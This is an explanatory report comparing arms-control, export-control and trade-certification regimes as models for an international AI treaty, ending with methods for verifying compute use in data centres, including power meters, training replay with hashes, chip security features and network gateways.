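The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, and it cheated from the beginning. Wasil and colleagues report that its secret programme, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's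 scale only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Negotiators spent six years drafting a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Its ambassador argued that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and Washington also feared that inspectors would learn companies' secrets. An AI treaty could easily face both objections. Inspectors may miss a violation if they can't see a developer's code, but giving them access creates a risk that they will steal it.

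Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began a new attempt to strengthen it in 2022. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a text by the end of August 2026. The package would create one body to promote peaceful cooperation and another to review new science. Delegates were still settling what future discussions of verification should cover. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). An Italian ambassador who had helped start the talks warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement.

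The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, fills some of the gaps left by the Biological Weapons Convention. Australia convened it in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. The group now has 43 members, including the European Union, and its control lists cover pathogens, laboratory equipment and related know-how as well as chemicals. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before making essentially the same sale. The group has no inspectors and cannot stop a country from collecting a pathogen within its own borders. Some developing countries resent the group because the convention promises them access to biology for peaceful purposes.

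### Chemical weapons as the contrast

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with a full inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members had to declare their weapons, the plants that had made them, and civilian factories that produce or use certain chemicals. The treaty ranks these chemicals in three schedules. A member may keep no more than one tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which has been used as a weapon, but factories also need it in bulk to make plastics. An AI treaty could rank models or training runs by danger in a similar way.

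OPCW inspectors routinely visit the declared sites. They also watched members destroy every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in total. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. No biological or nuclear treaty has a comparable record of disarmament.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere in that country, including at undeclared sites. The inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and the suspect cannot refuse them. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection. The host may cover sensitive equipment or let inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random, provided it finds another way to answer the accusation. This practice, called managed access, could suit data centres, where companies want to hide their code from inspectors.

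No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requested one and found nothing would be embarrassed, and it might face a retaliatory inspection. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by letting the inspectorate choose some undeclared sites to visit, so that those visits could happen without one government accusing another.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. However, the declaration was incomplete, and OPCW investigators established that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The organisation suspended Syria's rights in April 2021 but could do little more by itself, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia's vetoes protected Syria in the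 Security Council.

The IAEA also refers serious cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency that relied only on such referrals could do little about violations by the two countries that matter most.

Adding inspectors to the biological convention would only partly fix it, because biological weapons are harder to find than chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, so inspectors have something large to look for. A laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of bacteria from a single vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines. Inspections would have made a programme of 50,000 people harder to hide, but they might well miss a team of twenty.

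### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on lists of goods to keep from communist countries. Each member could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom had no founding treaty and no inspectors, so it depended on members to police their own companies. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for milling submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had misdescribed the machines to get an export licence, and the sale became known only because an employee of a trading company reported it.

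CoCom closed in 1994, after its main target had disappeared. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, meaning goods and software with both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on control lists and exchange information about certain sales and refusals. Each member decides whether to license its own exports, and no other member can veto them. A member can leave at any time.

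Changes to the arrangement's control lists require every member's agreement. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked updates, and other members have had to introduce new controls outside the group. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, adopted national controls on more chipmaking machines in 2023. The other members can't expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for that and some members would object anyway.

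A supplier group for AI chips would have to choose between these two models. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could run a strict group because they control most of the supply chain, but China would see it as a new CoCom aimed at itself. Including China would make the group more legitimate but would also let China block decisions. Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity would prevent any single member from blocking updates, though neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept being outvoted on something this important.

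### Encryption and hacking tools

Supplier groups have found software much harder to control than machines. For a long time, Western governments treated strong encryption as a military technology. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find by trial and error as a 40-bit key.

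These limits became outdated. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the export version of Netscape's browser. It took eight days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost about $250,000. That December, the Wassenaar members stopped controlling encryption of up to 56 bits. In 2000 they removed the key-length limit for mass-market products.

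By then the controls were doing more harm than good. Online shops needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and programmers could publish the code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, exported the books legally and scanned them in Europe. The closest parallel in AI is a control on exporting model weights that are already public. A cap on training is different because it would prevent the product from being made. But the fixed limits on key length are a warning for anyone writing a compute threshold into a treaty.

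Wassenaar members also control "intangible transfers" of listed technology, such as emails, downloads and technical advice by telephone. Customs officers can't stop these at a border, so governments depend on companies and universities to recognise what needs a licence and apply for one. National rules also differ.

In 2013 the members extended the lists to "intrusion software", programs that secretly get into a computer to take data or change how it works. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The new entries covered the systems that create, deliver and control such programs, and the technology for developing them.

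When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement this in 2015, security researchers objected that it would restrict their work. Someone who finds a flaw in foreign software often has to send the maker a working demonstration of the attack. The proposed rule could have required an export licence for that, but it would not have stopped criminals. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted work done to report flaws or respond to cyberattacks. American controls took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

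National discretion also weakened the controls in countries that adopted them sooner. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it the following year, after a leak exposed the company's customers. A treaty that restricted dangerous AI models would face both problems. It would need common licensing rules to limit national discretion. It would also need exemptions from the start for researchers who test models' safeguards, because they need to share successful attacks with colleagues abroad.

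### Chips as uranium, weights as germs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that comparisons can be useful even when AI and nuclear technology differ, because designers can learn from the differences what not to copy. The analogy is strongest for chips, which, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and made by a few suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* matches the IAEA's methods with possible equivalents for AI. A chip register would replace material accounting, and monitoring electricity use would replace environmental sampling. The paper quotes Baker's conclusion that, with some preparation, verification would be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed.

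Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so detectors at a border can sometimes find them, and a swab can reveal work that ended years ago. A smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Electricity use is a weaker clue because climate models and other scientific programs also need a lot of power. But AI chips fail or become outdated within several years, whereas plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. A cheat would therefore have to keep replacing chips, which would help inspectors. Better algorithms would offset some of this advantage by getting more out of old chips.

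Weights are more like pathogens, because a thief needs only one vial or one file to make any number of copies. A pathogen can also be made without a sample. In 2002, American scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Weights are even easier to copy, because copying them takes no laboratory skill and every copy is perfect.

Secure storage can work as long as very few people have a sample. Since the 1980s, the only declared stocks of smallpox virus have been at one site in the United States and one in Russia. The weights of a closed model are also held by few people, though far more people try to steal them. An open-weight model is more like a common bacterium that laboratories everywhere already keep. Unlike bacteria, though, model weights can't multiply by themselves, and they do nothing without chips.

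AI's commercial spread makes it harder to govern than nuclear or chemical technology. The IAEA has to cover about 1,300 nuclear facilities, most of which stay in one place. Ordinary businesses use the world's 20 million AI chips, and companies buy, rent and resell them all the time. Chemicals are a better precedent than nuclear facilities because they are also in everyday commercial use. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 inspections of civilian chemical plants a year, and the industry accepted them.

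Private ownership also makes inspection harder. A chemical company can show inspectors its tanks without giving away everything that makes it profitable, but an AI developer's code and weights are most of its value. The chemical treaty's managed access could partly solve this. Inspectors could count the chips and measure their electricity use without seeing the code, though this alone wouldn't tell them what the chips were computing.

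The most serious difference is speed. The IAEA took six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 730-fold in that time. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the IAEA a useful institutional model, despite AI's faster pace of change and the ease of copying software. To work, such an institution would need the authority to revise technical limits itself, because negotiating each change would take years.

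The table compares the regimes with the kind of AI treaty researchers have drafted. Its last row lists expected weaknesses, since no such treaty exists.

| Regime | What it controls | What members declare | Who inspects | Who limits supply | How a state leaves | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NPT) | Nuclear weapons and material | Nuclear material and sites | IAEA | Members, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Three months' notice | Iraq hid a programme; North Korea left and built a bomb |
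| Biological | Biological weapons | Laboratories, vaccine plants and outbreaks | Nobody | Australia Group | Three months' notice | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical | Chemical weapons and their ingredients | Stockpiles, weapons plants and some civilian factories | OPCW | Members, partly through the Australia Group | 90 days' notice | Syria kept using chemical weapons |
| CoCom (until 1994) | Strategic exports to communist countries | Proposed exceptions to the bans | Nobody | Members, each with a veto | At will | Companies evaded the controls |
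| Wassenaar | Arms and dual-use goods and software | Certain sales and refusals | Nobody | Each member under its own law | At will | Russia blocks updates; national rules differ |
| AI (draft treaties) | Large training runs and AI chips; in some drafts, research | Chips, data centres and large training runs | A new international body, with checks by the United States and China | Countries that make chips and chipmaking machines | Not agreed | Likely weak points: hidden chips, copied weights and better algorithms |

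## Could trade rules make countries adopt minimum standards?

Most of the draft AI treaties would deny chips to countries that don't join. Trading partners could also put pressure on a country that sells AI abroad by refusing its products until its laws met a minimum standard. Governments already put this kind of pressure on foreign airlines, shipowners and banks.

### What a minimum standard could require

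A minimum standard would probably require developers to get a licence, or at least register, before training a frontier model. It would probably also require them to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders evaluate it, protect its weights against theft and report serious incidents.

Trager and colleagues propose licensing models, companies and data centres separately. Before training a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^24 FLOP, a developer would tell the regulator which data and chips it planned to use. A company's licence would depend on its security and compliance record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. The regulator could then learn of a training run from the data centre even if the developer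 concealed it.

Parts of this standard are already law in some places. The European Union's AI Act covers models above 10^25 FLOP, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, starts at 10^26 operations and mostly requires disclosure. China's August 2023 rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, regardless of compute. Companies have extra duties if their service could influence public opinion.

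| Requirement | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or registration | Developers notify the Commission; no licence | None | Developers file influential services with the regulator before launch |
| Tests before release | Required | Large developers publish their methods and a summary of results | Required, mainly for forbidden content |
| Outside evaluation | The voluntary code asks for it, with exceptions | Large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators | Officials can test the service themselves |
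| Security for weights | Required | Large developers describe their measures | Only general cybersecurity duties |
| Incident reports | Required; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only under general cybersecurity rules |

These laws differ more than the table suggests. Chinese regulators want to know whether a chatbot will produce banned political content, while the European and Californian rules focus more on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A Chinese developer that served no one in mainland China could avoid China's 2023 rules. None of the three governments requires a licence to train a model, so all three would need new laws to meet the standard that Trager and colleagues describe. The United States would also need a federal law, or some way to show that its states together covered every developer.

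### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose a new International AI Organization that would write the standards with national regulators, audit each country and certify those that passed. To pass, a country would need both good laws and a regulator with the staff and powers to enforce them.

Certified countries would use their own trade laws to pressure uncertified countries to adopt the standards. They would refuse to import products that used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell chips and models there. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would apply the same condition only to chips.

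In the strongest version, a country would have to write these trade bans into its own law to stay certified, and a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Treaties are often weakly enforced because punishing a violator is expensive and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, customs officers would apply the bans automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

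Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would take more political will to launch. It could also unravel if one large market left, because the remaining members would have to either stop buying its AI products or change the rule, and some might leave too.

Small countries might not be able to afford an AI regulator. The organisation could monitor their companies for them, and the national government would only have to impose the penalties. Countries with leading developers would do their own inspections to protect trade secrets, but secrecy could still make it hard for the organisation to set standards. For example, it would need to know how efficient the newest algorithms are to choose a good compute threshold, and the country that had those algorithms might refuse to explain them. The organisation might then have to accept a recommended threshold on trust.

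### Airlines and ships

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground airlines, but national governments can. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of countries that don't. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023.

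Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded the agency, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The drop is weak evidence that the audits made flying safer, because aircraft, engines and air traffic control all improved over those 75 years, and the agency only began auditing every member in 1999.

Shipping is a closer parallel to AI developers moving abroad. Shipowners can register a ship almost anywhere, and many choose a "flag of convenience", a country with low taxes and few ties to the owner. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity on their registers. The International Maritime Organization audits these countries, but port authorities apply most of the pressure. Since 1982, a group of mostly European port authorities has coordinated its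 inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain unsafe ships, and they check a ship more often if ships with the same flag have a poor record. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the group's white list of good performers for years, so a flag of convenience need not mean low standards.

Since 2022, however, many tankers carrying Russian oil have sailed under false flags or the flags of countries with weak registries, and have avoided ports with strict inspections. An AI company could likewise sell only to uncertified countries. Online AI services would also be harder to inspect than ships because they don't have to pass through a port.

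### The price of a bad listing

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a grey list if they promise to fix them and on a blacklist if they don't cooperate. Banks can still do business with a grey-listed country, but many make extra checks or drop customers there because the business has become riskier and more expensive.

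*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. It estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by about 3%. The paper used a statistical method to select which possible influences, such as interest rates and economic growth, to control for.

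A newer estimate is much smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is a loss of $325 million to $650 million, compared with $1.9 billion under the IMF paper's estimate, which also measured inflows by the quarter. The estimates may differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the announcement from adjustments that banks had already made while the country was under review. Several earlier studies found little or no effect.

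Even the smaller loss would worry a finance minister, and Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40% to 70% of the fall is reversed after a country leaves the list. A country therefore has a stronger reason to reform before it is listed than afterwards. An AI organisation could reduce this problem by warning countries privately and giving them time to improve before it withdrew a certificate.

Listing countries does seem to get laws passed. According to Trager and colleagues, 36% of countries complied with the task force's 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76% in 2022. Nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented, and some researchers suspect that poorer countries adopt the rules mainly for show. AI auditors would have the same difficulty, because confirming that a country requires safety tests is much easier than finding out whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

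### How the ozone treaty gained its members

Many environmental treaties restrict trade with countries that have not joined them, as *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) explains. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and banned exports of them to non-members in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of listed products containing these CFCs, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans.

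South Korea is the clearest case of a country that joined under this pressure. Its factories made 36% of the country's supply of these chemicals in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards. The protocol threatened those exports to America and Europe, and South Korea joined in 1992. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cautions that Korea had other reasons too, including financial aid and a ten-year grace period for developing countries.

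Trade bans did not persuade India and China, which said they would join only if richer countries helped pay for the change. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries had joined before 1990. That year the members agreed to create a fund, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then grew quickly. The OECD study describes an "accelerator", in which each new member reduces the market left for countries outside and so gives them another reason to join. The protocol started with 46 ratifications and by 2009 had been ratified by every country, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

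AI would be a harder case than CFCs. Companies found substitutes for CFCs faster and more cheaply than they had expected, and sometimes saved money by switching. A country that gives up careless AI development may find no substitute as good. Its leaders may also doubt that the danger is real, whereas scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer.

### One country outside the scheme

Imagine a middle-sized country with 20,000 H100s, a start-up that sells AI models online, and a car industry that exports most of what it makes. Its government refuses to regulate AI, so the International AI Organization doesn't certify it, and most large markets apply the trade bans to it.

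The start-up loses its foreign customers first. Foreign companies that trained models in the country's data centres leave, because they can't sell those models at home. Nobody will legally sell the country new chips. The carmaker can keep exporting if it replaces the start-up's software with a model from a certified country. This protects thousands of jobs but also removes the carmaker's main reason to press the government to join. The data-centre owners and the start-up would have to lobby for membership themselves or move abroad.

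The country would still have its chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^27 in four years, although some would fail in that time. Its developers could also download open-weight models, distil closed ones through resellers, buy smuggled chips and sell to other uncertified countries. The scheme would work best on countries that want to earn money from AI. It would work badly on governments that want AI mainly for power, such as for their army or secret police, because they could accept the losses.

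Joining later would be fairly simple. The government could pass the required laws, ask the international organisation to monitor its few developers and reopen its markets once it passed the audit. Paragraph 8 of UNEP's *Article 4*, the ozone treaty's clause on trade with non-parties, even allows members to trade with a country that has not joined if they find that it follows the rules and has supplied data to prove it. An AI scheme could copy this for governments that accept the standards but don't want to join an organisation led by Washington or Beijing.

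### Finding AI inside a product

Customs officers would struggle to tell where the AI in a product came from. The ozone treaty's members had the same trouble with goods made using CFCs but no longer containing any, from electronics to frozen food. In 1993 an expert panel concluded that traces of CFCs would be very expensive to find in some products and impossible to find in others, and the members decided not to restrict trade in these goods.

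If a car contains a driving model, inspectors could ask to see the model and its records, much as they could check a refrigerator for CFCs. But if engineers used a chatbot to design the car's brakes, nothing in the car would show which chatbot they used, just as a circuit board doesn't show whether it was cleaned with CFCs. Online services would be even harder to check, because a company in a certified country could put its name on a model that it had secretly copied or adapted from an uncertified one.

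Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody audits, like those that track certified timber from forest to shop, and technical marks that record where a digital file came from. Both help honest companies prove what they sell, but a dishonest company could remove the mark or invent the records. A more practical scheme would cover only models and products that contain them, require importers to declare where the model came from, and fine those who lied. Large companies would probably comply, because they would have a lot to lose if an employee reported them.

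### Would world trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban one another's goods or favour one member over another. Trager and colleagues, who are defending their own proposal, argue that AI trade bans would qualify for exceptions that let governments protect human life or their essential security. WTO judges would ask how important the goal was, how much the ban contributed to it, how far it restricted trade and whether a milder measure would do. Trager's group thinks bans based on an international standard would probably pass if they reduced the risks. But it would be hard to show that an import ban reduced the risks if customs officers could not enforce it.

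A dispute about shrimp is a closer precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly by insisting on essentially its own rules, negotiating seriously with only some of the affected countries, and denying rejected countries a proper hearing. The United States corrected these faults, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001. An AI scheme would therefore be more likely to survive a WTO challenge if it accepted different laws with the same effect, invited every country to the talks, and gave rejected countries reasons and a right of appeal.

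The security exception is less certain. Governments used to claim that they alone could decide when it applied, but a WTO panel rejected this in 2019 in a case between Ukraine and Russia. Losing a case would have limited consequences today, because a government can block a ruling by appealing it. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. WTO law is therefore unlikely to stop a determined group of large countries. Retaliation would be a greater risk to them, but other countries would have less excuse to retaliate if the scheme followed the shrimp ruling.

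### Politics and military projects

Powerful countries could use certification to reward friends and punish rivals. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States abandoned in 2025, shows how this might look. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies, which could buy chips almost freely; countries under arms embargoes, which could not; and a large group in between. A country's group depended mainly on its relations with the United States rather than on its AI safety laws.

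Influential countries may also escape a bad rating. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but had not put Russia on either list by the end of 2024, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Trager and colleagues would give the countries with the most advanced AI industries reserved seats on the new organisation's board, alongside other countries and independent experts. The leading countries might never join without these seats, but they could use them to protect themselves from criticism. Public audit reports would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

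The plan would exempt military projects. It defines civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Aviation and shipping rules have a similar gap, since they generally don't cover air forces and warships. The gap matters more for AI, because a military model could be put to commercial use much more quickly than a warship could be converted into a cargo ship. A government could also label a company's riskiest project as defence work to avoid the safety tests. The scheme could require certification whenever a military model entered civilian use, but it couldn't prevent the military from keeping a dangerous model for its own use.

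### A bloc too large to exclude

Trade pressure works only if the members are much bigger customers than the countries outside. Suppose a country exports $10 billion worth of AI products a year and meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion a year. If members buy 10% of its exports, it loses only $1 billion a year in sales by staying out, so it doesn't join. It joins once members buy more than 20%, because the lost sales would then exceed the cost of meeting the standards.

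Now suppose a rival bloc with no standards refuses to trade with members. The members buy 45% of the country's exports and the rival bloc buys 40%. If the country joins the members, it keeps $4.5 billion in sales and spends $2 billion on the standards, which leaves $2.5 billion. If it sides with the rival bloc, it keeps $4 billion and spends nothing on standards. The country chooses lax rules even though the members buy more of its exports.

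China could easily lead such a bloc. It has its own chips and models and is the world's largest exporter of goods, many of which will contain Chinese AI. Banning all of those goods would be very expensive for other countries. A scheme without China might still raise standards among America's allies, but it would probably have little effect in Southeast Asia or Africa, where cheap Chinese models are attractive. A scheme without the United States would be weaker still. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding. That approach worked for the ozone treaty, but the treaty's first members included all the major producers.

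### Adding benefits to the controls

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives countries more reasons to join. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and stop non-members from undercutting them, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most countries willing to accept all three commitments could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be one of them.

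O'Keefe, like Trager and colleagues, would leave regulation to national governments and use trade restrictions against those that refuse to adopt minimum standards. Market access is the main incentive in Trager and colleagues' scheme, though they also want an international body to spread safe AI technology. O'Keefe would require the countries that gain most from AI to compensate the others. Poorer members would choose what they needed from a list that might include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running models, training for officials, or cash.

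The ozone treaty supports O'Keefe's point, since India and China joined only after richer countries had promised money. Many developing countries have no frontier AI industry to protect, so the threat of losing AI exports would have little effect on them. They would care more about affordable access to good models. The aid would have to be generous, because China may offer technology on easier terms.

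O'Keefe also warns that a country might take the benefits and then leave. It could keep any chips or model weights that members had given it. Remote access would be safer for the donors because they could switch it off, but that makes it unattractive to a country that has seen Washington cut off Anthropic's customers. The ozone fund had less of this problem because it mostly paid for factories to switch to other chemicals and for officials to run the phase-out, neither of which would help a country go back to CFCs. An AI fund could similarly pay for regulators, testing laboratories and better security. These would be of little use to a government planning to break the rules, but they would also be less tempting than chips.

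## Can countries check that others comply?

A country that had promised aid, chips or open markets to its treaty partners would want evidence that they were following the rules. For treaties that control AI chips, Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. All three have to work because, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a cheat only has to get past one check and will choose the weakest.

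### Inside a known data centre

Inspectors who know where a data centre is can count its chips, compare serial numbers with a register and check the seals on the equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 feasibility review, rates six verification methods and finds that only on-site inspection is ready to use. But a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are computing.

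Electricity use gives a rough idea of whether a data centre is training a large AI model, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips working hard for weeks. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. According to the review, the software was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. At that rate, it would mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 jobs, even in an honest data centre. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to fool it.

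Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done, then compare the total with what the owner declared. Any error in the measurement leaves room to cheat. If the sensors in a data centre with 100,000 H100s were accurate to within 2%, the owner could secretly use 2,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Those chips would need 40 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the same sensors might be good enough only for a treaty with a high threshold.

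Inspectors can check declared work more directly by re-running part of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this for AI treaties in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the chips regularly save a copy of the model's weights and compute a hash of it, a short string of characters that changes if any of the weights change. Inspectors get the hashes, so the developer can't alter the copies later without being caught. They then pick a few stretches of training at random. For each one, a computer that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training on the same data and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

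Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. If a share p of the records is false and they check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 20% of the records were false, checking ten would expose the fraud 89% of the time. If only 0.1% were false, inspectors would have to check about 3,200 to have a 96% chance of exposing it. The number of records they need to check hardly depends on the size of the training run.

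Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives slightly different numbers, because the chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and a cheater might fake a record that is close enough to pass. Shavit left the design of a provably secure method to future research, and according to the April review, this approach is still at the research stage. But exact repetition is getting easier. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that makes its model's calculations repeatable.

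Even a perfect match would prove only that the declared work took place. The owner might have done other work on the same chips, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

### Chips that report on themselves

The most precise records would come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. The H100 also has a confidential mode that isolates a program from the computer's owner and produces a signed statement of which software ran. According to the review, this mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

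Some researchers propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a case that erases the processor's secret keys if somebody opens it. This processor would monitor everything that entered or left the AI chip and could limit how the chip is used. The review found no working prototype. Better security features might also require replacing existing hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

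These devices have an unusual security problem, because the suspected cheat owns them and can take them to a laboratory. The review argues that they needn't be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves traces, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. A government laboratory could take a few chips apart, but it could hardly alter thousands one by one. According to the review, a secret flaw added at the factory is a greater concern, since every chip in the production run would have it.

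### Watching the network cables

Other devices could monitor the chips from outside, so states could add these devices to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a gateway that all of a data centre's traffic would have to pass through. The gateway computes hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the data. The inspectors can later choose a hash and require the owner to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer reruns the computation.

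Neither country has to trust a chip the other supplied. Each side provides some of the parts, and splitters in the optical fibre divide the light so both can watch the signals. The owner can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the owner hasn't changed those hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway in a software simulation but have not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The gateway would be useless if data could leave the building another way, so somebody would also have to monitor the site. A model's ordinary answers could also carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the owner of a cluster with 200,000 chips could use these answers to sneak out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replaying the answers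 more exactly would reduce this leak.

The gateway also doesn't record what happens inside the data centre. An owner could train and use a forbidden model there, sending out only small amounts of data.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that verification doesn't fail if one of them does. They describe six layers: security features on chips, devices that monitor the network, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer could expose cheating on its own.

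The layers also protect one another. A government that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of 287 people would do so. With 20 people, the chance would fall to 18%.

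The 1% figure is invented, and people in the same project are not independent, since they share the same fears and loyalties. The huge workforce of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, kept its secret for years. Whistleblowers are likely to be less reliable in countries that punish them severely. Fewer people could also know about a project if AI systems do more of the research.

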